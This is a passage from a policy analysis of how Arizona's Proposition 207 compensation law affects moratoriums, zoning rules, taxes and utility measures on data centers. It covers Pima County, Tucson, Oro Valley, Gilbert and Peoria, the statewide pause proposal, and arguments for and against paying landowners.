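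The pause may not delay anyone. It applies only to developers who have not yet submitted plans, and Ferguson noted that the county takes several months to process a data center permit anyway. A developer could spend the 120 days preparing an application and lose little time.

An owner in Pima County might find it easier to prove an existing right than the owners in Phoenix would. Allen, the supervisor who led the push for the moratorium, wrote in a memo to county officials that data centers were allowed "by-right" on some industrial parcels, Murphy reported. That statement would help an owner's claim. Proving a loss would be harder. An owner with suitable land and no project could still say that the land's price had fallen, but would need evidence that buyers cared about a four-month wait.

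The county cited public health and the need to revise its zoning code as reasons for the pause, according to *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium* (Cree, 2026). The county's Board of Health had asked for a halt, which would help the county if it had to prove in court that health and safety was its main purpose. Heinz's statements would weaken that case. In August, he explained the idea mostly as a way to give developers "guardrails and guidelines" and residents more transparency, according to *Pima County Considers Temporary Ban on Data Centers* (Schmidt, 2026). Around the time of the September vote, he told the health department to collect data on harms that data centers might cause, such as noise and air pollution, which suggests the county did not yet have much of this evidence when it voted.

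Counting from September 22, the moratorium expires around January 20, 2027. As of early December, the county does not appear to have extended it. An owner who wanted to sue over the pause under Proposition 207 had to send a demand by about October 22 and could sue starting in late December. If the county extends the pause, owners who missed the October date may get another chance.

The larger risk for the county is the permanent code, which the supervisors expect to vote on in December. Staff proposals include keeping data centers at least 200 feet from residential parcels, and the board voted 4-1 in August to start work on extra reviews and public hearings for data centers in the general industrial zone. If the new code replaces by-right approval with approval that the board can refuse, owners in that zone will have much the same complaint as owners in Phoenix, and they will have three years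 to make it.

The county keeps some control over Project Gravel without any new rule. The developers want to build it on the site of a former chemical plant, and it may never need the supervisors' approval. But the electric cooperative TRICO plans a substation there, which the supervisors would have to approve, Ferguson reported. If that requirement took effect before the developers acquired the land, they would have no claim under Proposition 207 over a refusal. They might still get power from a substation elsewhere.

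### The Goldwater Institute's letter

Later in September, the Goldwater Institute wrote to the supervisors asking them to rescind the moratorium. Schmidt (2026) reported in *Goldwater Institute Calls Pima County’s Data Center Ban Illegal* that the institute called the halt "unlawful" in the letter and also raised "concerns" under Proposition 207. The institute mainly argued that counties have only limited power to suspend lawful development, and can't do so merely to study an industry or finish rewriting a zoning code. Its attorney Jon Riches told Schmidt that the county had "just issued an outright ban", a description that overlooks the two exempt projects.

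The institute had not heard back when Schmidt's article appeared, and Allen said the county was considering a response. She defended the moratorium to Schmidt, arguing that the existing code "is inadequate to prevent irrevocable public harm from data centers" in the unincorporated county and does not address their water and energy use, their noise or how close they are to homes. She expected the county to finish the new code by the end of the year.

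Christy agreed with the institute. He warned that lawsuits under Proposition 207 could have "astronomical" costs, and said that because the county insures itself, any payment would come from its general fund. Costs that high are hard to believe for a four-month pause that exempts every known project, because an owner would have to show a large loss from a short delay to a project that hadn't reached the county yet. His warning is more plausible for the permanent code.

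### Arizona's laws on moratoriums

The institute's two objections rest on separate laws. Ten years before Proposition 207, the legislature passed a bill to restrict local moratoriums. Cities must follow A.R.S. 9-463.06, and counties must follow the Arizona Legislature's *11-833. Standards for enactment of moratorium; land development; limitations; definitions*. Even if these statutes allow a local government to adopt a moratorium, it may have to pay for it under Proposition 207.

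| | County moratorium statute | Proposition 207 |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner disputes | The county's power to adopt the pause | The county's refusal to pay for it |
| When the owner can sue | Within 30 days of adoption | After a demand and a 90-day wait |
| What the owner wants | An end to the pause | Money |
| Who may recover legal fees | Whichever side wins | Only the owner |

The county must publish a notice at least 30 days before the final hearing, hold that hearing, and make written findings that justify the halt. More than a month passed between the August and September votes, so the county had time to publish the notice.

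The findings that Arizona's moratorium statute requires are harder for Pima County to make. The statute allows a moratorium on "urban" land if water, sewers or streets would otherwise run short. But it defines all unincorporated land as "rural", so the county apparently can't use that ground, even where water is short. The county must instead show a "compelling need for other public facilities", such as police and fire stations, which the statute defines as "a clear and imminent danger to the health and safety of the public". It must also find that its existing rules can't prevent "irrevocable public harm", that the alternatives are unsatisfactory, that the moratorium doesn't unreasonably restrict land outside the affected area, and that it has a work plan and schedule.

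Allen's defense of the moratorium repeats the statute's phrase about irrevocable harm almost exactly, so the county probably had the statute in mind. But the exemptions weaken the county's case, because if the only two data centers under discussion can go ahead, it is hard to say what the imminent danger is. The county could answer that a rush of new applications was likely, and that the zoning code would have allowed some of them without a hearing. That might justify caution, but "clear and imminent danger" is a demanding standard, and the institute seems to have the better argument.

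Only a landowner harmed by the moratorium can sue under the statute, so the institute would have needed one as a client. The 30 days ended around October 22. A landowner who missed that deadline could still have a claim under Proposition 207.

A county that could prove a clear and imminent danger to public health would probably also qualify for the health and safety exemption from Proposition 207. A county that paused development just to gain time for planning would have trouble under both laws.

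Allen told Schmidt that state law caps moratoriums at four months and allows one extension, but the statute differs slightly. Its 120-day cap applies to one kind of moratorium on "urban" land, so it may not cover unincorporated land. Where the cap does apply, the statute permits "additional periods" of up to 120 days each, with no stated limit on their number. For each extension, the county must publish another notice at least 30 days before a hearing, so a hearing by January 20 would require notice by about December 21. Parts of the county statute refer to "the city or town". The drafters seem to have copied these parts from the city version, which may explain the odd definitions.

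The statute also requires a county to let owners with a vested right apply for a waiver. The owner of an empty industrial parcel might not qualify for the waiver but could still have an existing right under Proposition 207.

It is less clear whether a permanent ban can count as a moratorium. State Senator Lauren Kuby, a Democrat, thinks it can. In January 2026, she asked Mayes to investigate the town of Chino Valley, which had banned large solar and wind projects without making the findings the city statute requires. Kuby (2026) argued in *Legislator Request for Attorney General Investigation* that a city may decide where a use belongs but may not refuse it everywhere. If that were right, a town that banned data centers outright would need to prove either a shortage of public facilities or a compelling need, and to set an end date.

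Kuby's argument is doubtful. Under the county statute, refusing a permit because a project conflicts with the zoning does not count as a moratorium. If the city statute has the same definition, Chino Valley could say that it simply changed its zoning. Kuby's argument would also be awkward for Democrats who support local bans on data centers. But the letter is a useful reminder of why the legislature acted in 1996. The legislature found that moratoriums could harm property rights, housing and the economic plans of neighboring governments, but also that short, limited ones could be "both necessary and desirable".

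### The statewide proposal

The moratorium statutes restrict only local governments, so the legislature would not have to meet any of these requirements. It could also amend the statutes by an ordinary vote. Proposition 207, however, applies to the state as well.

On August 31, 2026, Mayes called for a statewide pause to last until Arizona had a plan for the industry's growth. She cited the cut in Colorado River water, requests by the utilities Arizona Public Service and Tucson Electric Power to raise rates by more than 10 percent, and an Arizona State University study that found data centers can warm their surroundings by up to four degrees Fahrenheit. The release from the Arizona Attorney General's Office did not mention Proposition 207 or who would compensate landowners.

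Her reasons would matter if owners made claims. Water shortages and extra heat in a Phoenix summer are dangerous, so they could support using the health and safety exemption. Higher power bills are mainly an economic complaint, though some households might respond by turning off their air conditioning.

Governor Katie Hobbs rejected the idea three days later. "I don’t think a statewide moratorium is the answer," she said at a press conference, according to *Gov. Hobbs won’t pause Arizona data center development* (2026). She thought data centers made sense in some places, as long as they paid for themselves and didn't raise other people's utility bills.

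In a Noble Predictive Insights poll, 57 percent of registered voters opposed new large data centers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *To build or not to build?* (2026). But during the campaign, the Republican ticket for governor opposed a moratorium and wanted to leave the decision to local communities, and the two Democrats running for the Corporation Commission had not joined Mayes's call. The Arizona Chamber of Commerce & Industry jokingly invited supporters of a pause to give up social media and online banking. Its executive vice president, Courtney Coolidge, did not expect the proposal to succeed.

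Democrats won the governor's office and both chambers of the legislature on November 3. Priest (2026), in *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta*, reported that anger about data centers had helped them win but could cause friction among them. Beck (2026), in *How data centers could test Arizona Democrats’ unity*, saw the same risk.

Since then, Mayes has kept to her position, telling Boan that there should be no new data centers "until we get our hands on whether we have the power" to run them. Priya Sundareshan, the incoming Senate president, has been more cautious than Mayes, saying that a moratorium "may well be one way to go" while lawmakers work out requirements on water and energy.

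Boan reported that a representative of Hobbs had joined them in saying the legislature would take up a moratorium in January. But the governor's spokesman, Christian Slater, talked about making the current freeze on tax breaks permanent and creating "guardrails" on energy costs and water use, neither of which would halt building. Hobbs may have softened since September, but Slater's comments are consistent with her earlier refusal. A bill would need either her signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

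A pause might also start later than its supporters hope. Most Arizona laws take effect 90 days after the legislative session ends, usually in late summer or fall. An emergency law can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would probably need Republican votes. Developers would use the delay to seek approvals, which many could get before the pause began. Companies filed 113 applications in the roughly two weeks before the freeze on tax breaks took effect in June 2026, AZ Luminaria reported.

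### What the state might owe

If the legislature halted data centers directly, owners would demand compensation from the state, even where a city or county refused the permit. If it instead let cities adopt their own pauses, any city that did so would be liable. City officials who want fewer data centers would therefore presumably prefer a direct statewide halt.

The state's general fund has recently been around $17 billion a year, more than eight times the size of Phoenix's, so the state could absorb a judgment that would be disastrous for Marana. But it might have more trouble settling a claim. Phoenix can end one whenever its council votes for a waiver. The legislature is usually out of session for about half the year, so the state could miss the 90-day deadline for exempting an owner unless the law let an agency grant waivers.

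On November 18, the Arizona Republic reported that efforts to restrict data centers face "a costly hurdle" in Proposition 207. The Arizona Daily Star also ran the article, under the title *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown*. The cost of a statewide pause would depend mostly on which projects it stopped.

Mayes called for a pause on approving and building new data centers. A halt to approvals would affect owners still at an early stage. Many of them need a rezoning and so could not claim compensation, and those who need a special permit could claim only for the lost chance of getting it. A halt to construction could also affect owners who already have their permits. They can easily prove their rights, and the value of their land depends heavily on finishing on time.

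A pause that spared approved projects would therefore be cheaper but would also stop fewer data centers. John Kavanagh, who will lead the Republican minority in the Senate, told Boan that the Democrats' efforts would "probably make no difference" because more than 100 data centers were already in the pipeline. That number seems to come from applications for tax breaks, not building permits, so some of those projects may still need local approval. Mayes, however, said she would like to halt Menlo's campus in Ahwatukee, which is well past that stage. If a pause applied to Menlo, it could demand compensation from the state, even if Phoenix had done nothing wrong. Aligned could do the same, because its waiver protects it only from the city's ordinance.

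Multiplying the $753 million in demands that AZBEX reported in Phoenix by the state's share of data center land would be a poor way to estimate the cost of a statewide pause. The owners produced the Phoenix figure themselves, and it covers a permanent rule, whereas most of the loss from a short pause disappears when the pause ends. Phoenix also exempted projects with site plan approval, so the figure leaves out the most advanced projects, which a halt to construction would include. Land near a substation in west Phoenix also costs far more than desert in Cochise County, where SpaceX plans a 747-acre site that Mayes also wants to stop.

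Mayes did not estimate the cost when she proposed the pause, and it could vary widely. If a one-year pause stopped 100 sites like the $40 million parcel and each owner lost $3.6 million, the total would be roughly $360 million. If only 20 of those owners had an existing right and were ready to build, the total would be roughly $73 million. A permanent ban on all 100 would cost roughly $1.5 billion.

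The pause Mayes described would have no fixed end date, which makes it more expensive. Buyers would have to guess how long the state would take to write its plan, and an owner's appraiser could assume three years or more. A statute that set an end date would make such a long estimate harder to justify. Lawmakers could still extend the pause, but they would have to consider the cost of each extension.

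## Restrictions designed to avoid or limit claims

Proposition 207 requires compensation only when a land use law takes away a right the owner already had. Cities that want fewer data centers can therefore reduce their risk of claims by restricting uses that owners had no right to, or by using measures that don't regulate land use.

### Tucson's strict zoning

On August 5, 2026, Tucson's council voted 6-1 for zoning rules that stop just short of banning data centers. AZ Luminaria (2026) reported that the city attorney's office had advised against a ban or a moratorium, and had said a ban could create legal risk under the Private Property Rights Protection Act. The rules cover any data center that has more than 25,000 square feet of floor space or uses more than 20 megawatts. Its developer needs a Planned Area Development or a Planned Community Development, two kinds of custom zoning that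 the council approves or refuses site by site.

The rules became much stricter while staff were drafting them. The February figures below come from the City of Tucson's *Community Meeting Large-Scale Data Centers Zoning* (2026), and the August figures come from its *Draft Redline Code Amendment Large-Scale Data Centers*, the text that went to the council.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
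| Size covered | Over 50,000 square feet | Over 25,000 square feet or 20 megawatts |
| Distance from homes and schools | 400 feet | Half a mile |
| Distance from shops and offices | 200 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Heavy industrial land | Special exception from the council | Custom zoning only |
| Landscaped border | 20 feet | 40 feet |

The half-mile rule excludes a lot of land. A single house rules out about 500 acres around it.

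Buildings can't be taller than 50 feet or cover more than 40 percent of the site. The rest must stay natural open space permanently, unless the council lets the developer protect at least twice as much land elsewhere. An independent engineer must study the noise, including sound too low to hear, and the data center must meet the city's existing limits of 55 to 65 decibels at the property line, depending on the time of day. Generators can be used only for backup, and batteries must be able to run the site for two hours. The developer must show that it has enough water, and can't use drinking water for cooling unless the project falls under a separate ordinance on large water users.

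Most residents who spoke at the hearing wanted a complete ban. They argued that half a mile was too short to protect people from noise and heat, and that the rules lacked penalties. City Manager Tim Thomure acknowledged that the city was not equipped to monitor data centers, though it could make operators pay for monitoring. Vivek Bharathan, an organizer with the No Desert Data Center Coalition, objected that the remaining sites were mostly south of the city, where many residents are Latino or have low incomes. The council told staff to keep studying a ban, and Council Member Miranda Schubert promised to look into the health and safety exemption.

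Council Member Kevin Dahl was comfortable with the rules because the council would still vote on every project. "I can guarantee," he said, that the current members would refuse any hyperscale (very large) data center. Residents therefore have something close to a ban for now, although a future council could approve these projects. Dahl's guarantee could also be expensive if an owner ever proved an existing right. The owner's appraiser would quote it to show that the project had almost no chance of approval, which would make the loss about as large as under a ban.

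### Could an owner still claim against Tucson?

Requiring a rezoning doesn't by itself protect a city from claims. The $350 million claim against Marana is over a rezoning requirement much like Tucson's. AZBEX reported that the Phoenix owners object to new conditions on a use they say their zoning already permitted.

Tucson's best defense is that nobody had a right to build a large data center there in the first place. By September 2025, the city's zoning administrator had decided that large data centers were most like a "Generating System", the category for power plants. Murphy reported that this was because both produce "massive amounts of a product" for an interconnected network, provide an essential service and affect their surroundings in similar ways. The code doesn't allow generating systems in any ordinary zone, so even before the council voted, a large data center needed a Planned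 Area Development.

The comparison with a power plant is a little strained, since a data center consumes electricity. But courts may accept that a zoning administrator's decision settles what an owner may build. If they do, Tucson is fairly safe, while Phoenix is exposed to claims because its administrator had allowed data centers through an informal interpretation. If courts look only at the wording of the code, Phoenix's position improves, but a Tucson owner could argue that the old code allowed a large data center as storage, which is how the city had classified smaller ones.

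Owners could also cite the city's own words in a claim. In City of Tucson's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), planners told residents that data centers were "already permitted under existing code", so an outright ban would be "challenging". The city could plausibly answer that it meant permitted through custom zoning, because its February presentation described large data centers as "permitted as a PAD or PCD".

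The ordinance is probably most vulnerable to claims over medium-sized data centers. Tucson has at least six buildings used mainly as data centers, ranging from about 3,200 to 39,000 square feet. Planners first proposed a threshold of 50,000 square feet so that the strict rules wouldn't apply to buildings like these. The final threshold of 25,000 square feet still exempts buildings the size of the smaller ones, but not a new building as big as the largest. If the owner of an industrial lot could previously have built a 35,000-square-foot data center classified as storage, the owner has lost that right, and the lot may be too close to homes for the owner to regain it.

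Such a claim would be fairly small. A building of that size might need 4 acres. At the premium of $725,000 an acre from the Avondale sales, the loss would be about $3 million. Land in Tucson may well be cheaper. The council could have avoided most of this risk by keeping the higher threshold.

An owner has until about late summer 2029 to sue. The City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) gives September 4, 2026 as the effective date, but AZBEX reported that the rules took effect immediately. A careful owner would therefore count the time to sue from the August vote.

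### Refusing a request

A city takes even less risk when it turns down a rezoning, because the owner keeps their existing rights. Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, refused a $2.5 billion data center project despite lobbying by former US Senator Kyrsten Sinema, Deseret News reported. If a rezoning would have raised a site's value from $25 million to $40 million, the owner misses out on $15 million when the city refuses. But the owner has no claim under Proposition 207, because the land is still worth $25 million.

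Tucson used the same power against Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex planned on 290 acres outside the city. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the project could use city water. The council unanimously refused in August 2025. Tucson had no zoning power over the land, and the refusal did not change what its owner could build there.

It also didn't stop the project. Pima County approved the sale of the land and a rezoning, and Beale now plans to cool the buildings with air. The first phase would use 286 megawatts. Tucson kept a large new customer off its water system, but it has no say over the project's noise or power use. If it had annexed the site, it could have bargained for limits on both. Residents told the council in 2026 that contractors had taken Tucson water to the construction site without permission, so the city's water may not be fully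 protected.

Refusal works only when the owner needs something from the city, so it can't stop a by-right project. A city that adds a special permit requirement and then refuses the permit can still face a claim, because the owner can challenge the law that created the requirement.

### Waivers signed in advance

Before approving a rezoning, a city can ask the owner to waive any claims over it. This differs from a binding waiver, in which the government makes the promise. The Act, at A.R.S. 12-1134(I), allows an owner and a government to agree to waive a claim over a "proposed action" by the government or an action the owner requested.

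Cities can use a standard form, the League of Arizona Cities and Towns' *Waiver of Rights and Remedies Under A.R.S. §12-1134*. In it, the owner accepts all the council's conditions on a particular rezoning, use permit or other approval, and gives up any claim for lost value resulting from that approval. The city clerk records the agreement with the county within ten days, and it also binds later owners.

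The waiver is useful because a rezoning can take rights away as well as add them. Suppose a farm is zoned for houses, and the council rezones it for a data center with a strict noise limit and a wide strip of open space. The owner can no longer build houses, and might later argue that the conditions left the land worth less than before. Such a claim is often worth little, since owners seldom ask for a rezoning that lowers the value of their land, but the waiver costs the city almost nothing.

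The model form doesn't cover laws the council passes later. If the city approved a data center in 2026 and banned expansions in 2028, the owner could still file a claim over the ban. A city could draft a broader form, but a court might decide that an owner can't waive a claim over a "proposed action" before anyone has proposed it. The form also doesn't help with owners who never apply for anything, because they never sign it. A landowner who held a by-right site when the rules changed can send a demand without filing an application.

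Gilbert, a town southeast of Phoenix, is considering an ordinance that would require applicants to submit a "Proposition 207 (diminution in value) waiver form" for every new or expanded data center. In *Z26-01 LDC Text Amendment*, DiSanto (2026) presented the draft to the planning commission in July. Every project would also need a special use permit, and the town would not supply drinking water for cooling.

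Gilbert's form could bind an owner who applies before getting legal advice. A well-advised owner who thinks the new rules took away a right would demand compensation before applying. If the town replied that the owner had to apply first, and therefore sign the form, the owner could point out that the Act doesn't require owners to apply for a change in how the law affects their land before they demand compensation.

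The draft could also bar data centers from small sites. Buildings and equipment would have to be at least 400 feet from every property line, so a square parcel would need to be nearly 15 acres to fit any. On a square 40-acre parcel, only about 6 acres would be usable. An owner who had been able to build on a small parcel could argue that the setback was effectively a ban. However, Gilbert may be less exposed to claims than Phoenix, because the draft's table of uses appears to show that data centers in Gilbert already needed a use permit.

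### Taxes, water and electricity

The Act exempts laws that "do not directly regulate an owner's land". Governments can therefore make data centers more expensive to build or run without compensating landowners, even if land prices fall as a result. Suppose higher electricity rates cost a data center an extra $1 million a year. Buyers who want a 10 percent return might pay up to $10 million less for the site. The owner's uncompensated loss could then exceed the $8.5 million loss in the earlier example of a rezoning with an even chance of approval.

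Arizona has already used its tax law this way. Data centers could get up to ten years of exemptions from state and local sales and use taxes on equipment. Under H.B. 4168, the state accepts no new applications from July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2029, according to KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026). The freeze adds $80 million to $90 million to the cost of $1 billion of equipment at a combined tax rate of 8 or 9 percent, which is typical of Arizona cities. A landowner would have difficulty arguing that this is a land use law, because the owner may still build whatever the zoning allowed before.

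The freeze had support from both parties. Governor Katie Hobbs had asked for a full repeal of the tax break, and Republican leaders put the three-year pause in their budget deal (Moore, 2026, *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause*). In January, Hobbs had argued that ending the incentive struck the right balance because "we're not telling cities what they can or can't do" (Priest, *Legislature sees bipartisan support for new data center regulation*).

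But the freeze can't keep a data center out of a particular neighborhood, and a company determined to build in Phoenix can pay the tax. Data centers that already qualified keep their exemptions, and companies rushed to apply before the deadline. Making the freeze permanent could also be difficult. Most of the data center bills proposed in Arizona would raise state revenue and so need a two-thirds vote, according to AZ AI Agenda.

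Cities have more control over water. Tucson adopted an ordinance on large water users a little over a week after it refused Project Blue, according to KJZZ's *After ousting Project Blue, Tucson adopts new city regulations for large water* (2025). New or expanded developments that expect to use about 7.5 million gallons a month or more need the council's approval for a conservation plan, and at least 30 percent of their water must be reclaimed. The city can fine users who break the rules or suspend their service. Copper Courier reported that applications are public records, which addresses some of the complaints about secrecy around Project Blue.

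Tucson's ordinance should be fairly safe from claims because the city is acting as a supplier setting terms for its customers. Covering every large user also makes it safer, since an owner might argue that a rule aimed only at data centers is really a zoning rule. A flat refusal to serve a site where zoning allows a data center would be riskier, because without water the owner might be unable to build anything. The state water rules that Buckeye Tartesso is challenging differ because the company says they kept it from subdividing its land, and the Act expressly covers subdividing.

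The main practical weakness of water rules is that an air-cooled data center can stay below the threshold. Water fees have the same weakness, because air-cooled sites would pay very little. Hobbs proposed charging data centers what households pay for water, about one cent a gallon, according to Deseret News. A site using 100 million gallons a year would pay $1 million, more than five times the roughly $184,000 it would owe under Marana's proposed deal.

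Electricity rates also affect those sites. The Arizona Corporation Commission could approve a separate tariff, or schedule of charges, that makes large users pay for the power plants and lines built to serve them. The Arizona Attorney General's Office has blamed recent requests for rate increases partly on the cost of serving data centers. The utility APS provides about 8,200 megawatts and has requests for as much as 30,000 more, so it could charge high rates and still have customers.

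A tariff only works if large users can't avoid it by negotiating their own rates. Attorney General Kris Mayes challenged Tucson Electric Power's agreement to serve Project Blue, arguing that a loophole let the utility and the developer set a rate in private, without a hearing on the evidence. The utility called such criticism false or misleading. A tariff from the commission also wouldn't cover customers of SRP, which sets its own rates. Cities can't impose a tariff on either utility.

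### New rules in Oro Valley and Peoria

Oro Valley, a town north of Tucson, considered zoning like Tucson's but chose a ban. On October 27, 2026, its planning commission voted 4-1 to require council approval of a special rezoning for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, and permits for smaller ones. The next day the council instead voted 7-0 to prohibit all standalone data centers, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley bans standalone data centers, sets aside permit approach for now* (2026). Businesses can still have their own server rooms.

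Oro Valley will have trouble arguing that owners had no existing right to build data centers. Staff told the commission that the code allowed data centers of any size in commercial and tech park zones, and that the town would legally have to approve an application that met the code, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley panel backs ban on 'hyperscale' data centers, adds tougher reporting* (2026). Phoenix owners have no statement this clear. Even the commission's milder plan would have taken away a by-right use, so Oro Valley could not have gained Tucson's defense by copying its rules.

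The health and safety exemption may not help much either. Mayor Joseph Winfield cited the town's limited land for employers, water conservation, demands on the electric system and "community character" as reasons for the ban. He also described it as a first step, with a thorough study to follow, so the council voted before gathering much of the evidence a court would want. A staff member had told the commission that the 20-megawatt cutoff was "purely by judgment". Tucson uses the same cutoff, so an owner there might quote the remark too.

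Oro Valley's best argument is probably that its landowners lost little. Town staff said nobody had asked to build a hyperscale data center there and they didn't expect anyone to. But they noted that some sites were as large as Menlo's 38-acre campus in Ahwatukee. At the Avondale premium, the loss on 38 acres would be about $28 million, if the owner could show that a data center company would have bought the land and could have gotten power.

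No one appears to have mentioned Proposition 207 at either public meeting. When the commission's chair, Anna Clark, asked about the legal implications of banning a use the code permitted, Town Attorney Steven Zraick said he would rather not give legal advice in public. The commission then met privately for about 20 minutes.

Peoria, a suburb northwest of Phoenix, has more time to plan. City leaders agreed in September 2026 to update data center rules that are about 20 years old, according to Santa Cruz's *Metro Phoenix city to tighten data center rules after 20 years*. Aligned Data Centers, which demanded $75 million from Phoenix, plans a campus of about 916,000 square feet on 95 acres in Peoria. That gives city staff an obvious reason to warn the council about Proposition 207, though it isn't clear whether they have.

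The zoning at Aligned's Peoria site already allows data centers, and the city's review of the site plan is administrative, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *Aligned Data Centers moves ahead with two-building campus in Peoria* (2026). Aligned bought the land in October 2024, before any new rules. If Peoria imposed a special permit on the project now, the company could probably prove an existing right more easily than in Phoenix, where it had to rely on an informal interpretation.

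The size of the loss would be easier to dispute. Aligned paid $43.2 million for the land, according to *Aligned Data Centers plots suburban complex after Phoenix restrictions* (Malone Méndez, 2026). That is about $455,000 an acre, slightly less than the price of the ordinary industrial site in Avondale. The city's appraiser could therefore argue that the right to build a data center added little to the price. Aligned could respond that the land became more valuable as power grew scarce.

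Peoria could avoid that dispute by exempting projects already under review, as Phoenix did for projects with site plan approval. Planning Director Chris Jacques said in May that the city had no other data centers in the pipeline, so the exemption might cover only Aligned. Other owners in the same zoning district could still file claims if the new rules took away their right to build data centers. To limit those claims, Peoria could keep data centers as a by-right use there and tighten only the standards that protect health, such as noise limits.

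## Arguments for keeping or changing the law

Supporters of Proposition 207 argue that the public should pay landowners when it wants to restrict their land. Critics say the law rewards some owners for luck and discourages rules that communities need. Both sides made these arguments long before anyone tried to limit data centers, mostly in disputes over housing and historic districts.

### The case for paying owners

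The Goldwater Institute argues that owners bought their land knowing what use the rules allowed, and planned around those rules. Its paper *Protecting Private Property Rights*, by Sandefur and Sandefur, calls it unfair to change the rules "in the middle of the game", because the owner still has to pay the mortgage and the taxes.

They also argue that a government owes an owner nothing for stopping him from polluting a neighbor's land, just as it owes a robber nothing for taking his gun. But if it makes an owner keep land as wildlife habitat, they say, the public gets something it would otherwise have to buy. Before 2006, Pima County told Kent and Judith Wonders to set aside 45 acres for native plants. This cost them 30 percent of their property's value, and a court held that the county owed them nothing.

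Sandefur and Sandefur conclude that everyone should share the cost of land-use restrictions, and quote a US Supreme Court opinion that these burdens "should be borne by the public as a whole". Some people object that governments can't afford to pay. Sandefur and Sandefur reply that somebody always bears the cost of a restriction, so a government that can't afford it should restrict less.

*Data Centers* (Springman and Beard, 2026), another Goldwater paper, applies the argument to data centers. It says that a large data center deserves no more suspicion than a large factory, and that the owners of both have the same right to build. But it overstates the law when it says that retroactive zoning restrictions on data centers "violate" Proposition 207, which requires payment but doesn't forbid restrictions.

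### Who created the lost value?

Critics can answer that the owners did little to earn much of the lost value they want compensation for. Someone who bought a farm decades ago did not create the demand for AI computing, and usually did not build the nearby substation.

Suppose the owner paid $5 million for the parcel, now worth $40 million if a data center is allowed and $25 million if not. After a ban, the owner would still be $20 million ahead, yet the public would owe the owner another $15 million. If the land is a working farm, the owner has probably paid little property tax on the gain, because Arizona taxes farmland on its value for farming.

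Owners can reasonably reply that if the city took the same parcel for a fire station, it would have to pay today's market price, whatever they had paid. Homeowners also keep gains they did nothing to earn. And landowners bear the losses when prices fall, since no one would compensate them if the AI boom ended. A company that recently bought land at a data center price may have made no gain.

Critics also doubt that owners could count on the rules staying the same. Sparks notes that American law has long allowed limits on property to change as the public's needs change, so buyers always took that risk. But Proposition 207 has been part of Arizona's rules since December 2006, so people who bought land after that could reasonably expect compensation for a new restriction, and may have paid more because of it. The argument that owners relied on the rules is weaker for families who have owned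 their land since before then.

Florida's 1995 law gives more weight than Arizona's to what an owner has invested. As Hamilton and Gardner (2025) explain in *Legislative Responses to the Regulatory Takings Conundrum*, a Florida owner must show an "inordinate" burden, which can depend on whether the owner had reasonable expectations backed by investment. A company that had paid for power studies would probably do better under that test than a farmer whose land had only risen in price. Hamilton and Gardner want other states to copy Arizona, and they prefer its simpler test because they find Florida's wording too vague.

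### What the neighbors get

Proposition 207 lets owners claim compensation when a rule on their own land reduces its value, but not when the city allows something next door that does so. Suppose a waiver lets a data center go ahead. The waiver preserves $15 million of the site's value, but the data center lowers the value of each of 200 nearby houses by $50,000. The neighbors lose $10 million in total and have no claim under the Act. The Ahwatukee residents relied on nuisance law for this reason.

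An owner who receives a waiver can even gain from the restriction. Sparks points out that landowners benefit when a rule binds their neighbors, and that an exempt owner keeps this benefit without following the rule. If Phoenix limits data centers across the city, sites that still allow them become scarcer, so a site with a waiver may be worth more than it was before the ordinance.

Owners reply that nobody has a right to control what a neighbor builds. Letting neighbors claim compensation would also be impractical, because a city that allowed apartments on one street might owe money to every homeowner nearby. Cities can already protect people from noise without paying anyone, and Sandefur and Sandefur think cities should enforce noise rules instead of banning a land use.

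Landowners and their neighbors have very unequal remedies, although there is a reasonable case against paying neighbors for every drop in their property values. A landowner can start a claim with a letter and never owes the city's legal fees. A neighbor with a nuisance claim has to prove unreasonable harm, often after the data center is running.

People also disagree about whether data centers harm others, which matters because even Sandefur and Sandefur would not pay an owner to stop causing harm. The Arizona Attorney General's Office says the cost of serving data centers is helping to raise power bills. Springman and Beard blame energy policy instead, and point out that Virginia has below-average rates despite its many data centers. Beard told Deseret News that large users tend to subsidize households over the life of a power plant. The article also cited a Harvard Law School report that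 found the industry's fast growth could shift long-term costs onto households.

Virginia's low rates don't show whether data centers raise other customers' electricity bills, because rates might have been even lower without them. The effect probably depends on the rates regulators set for large users. The Act's exemption covers health and safety but not household budgets, so a city that restricted data centers to keep bills down might have to compensate a landowner even if the restriction prevented a real harm.

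### The threat of a claim

Critics also worry that councils will drop rules that would have survived in court. If an owner demands $50 million and the city's lawyers think they have a 90 percent chance of winning, the city still faces an expected loss of $5 million, plus its legal costs. A cautious council might therefore give up a rule that was probably exempt.

A city that violates Proposition 207 may also risk its state funding, because a 2016 law lets legislators ask the attorney general to investigate local governments for violating state law. Hamilton and Gardner consider this further pressure on cities to comply.

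Supporters want councils to feel some pressure from the cost of their rules. In its commentary on the Sedona rental case, the Goldwater Institute argued that governments were fighting the law because they were discovering how expensive their rules were. Hamilton and Gardner similarly argue that a council that waives a rule instead of paying compensation has shown that it didn't think the rule was worth the cost.

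Peace and quiet may be worth more to residents than it costs the landowner, but it doesn't bring in money to compensate the landowner, and Proposition 207 did not create a fund for claims. Hamilton and Gardner acknowledge that the law gives cities no straightforward way to pay without risking a lawsuit, which pushes them toward waivers even when they would rather pay.

### Evidence that the law deters regulation

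Several governments have dropped, delayed or weakened rules because of the law:

| Place | What the government wanted to do | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2007 to 2009 | Adopt two downtown plans, each affecting more than 1,000 owners | Delayed both while asking owners to waive claims | Sparks |
| Glendale, around 2007 | Limit vacation rentals | City attorneys expected the law to prevent it | Sparks |
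| Tucson, around 2008 | Restrict "mini-dorms", large student rentals | Council backed away | Sparks |
| Maricopa County, around 2008 | Freeze building permits near Luke Air Force Base | Lifted the freeze after claims | Sandefur and Sandefur |
| Flagstaff, 2021 | Restrict high-occupancy housing | Exempted about 70 properties | Hamilton and Gardner |

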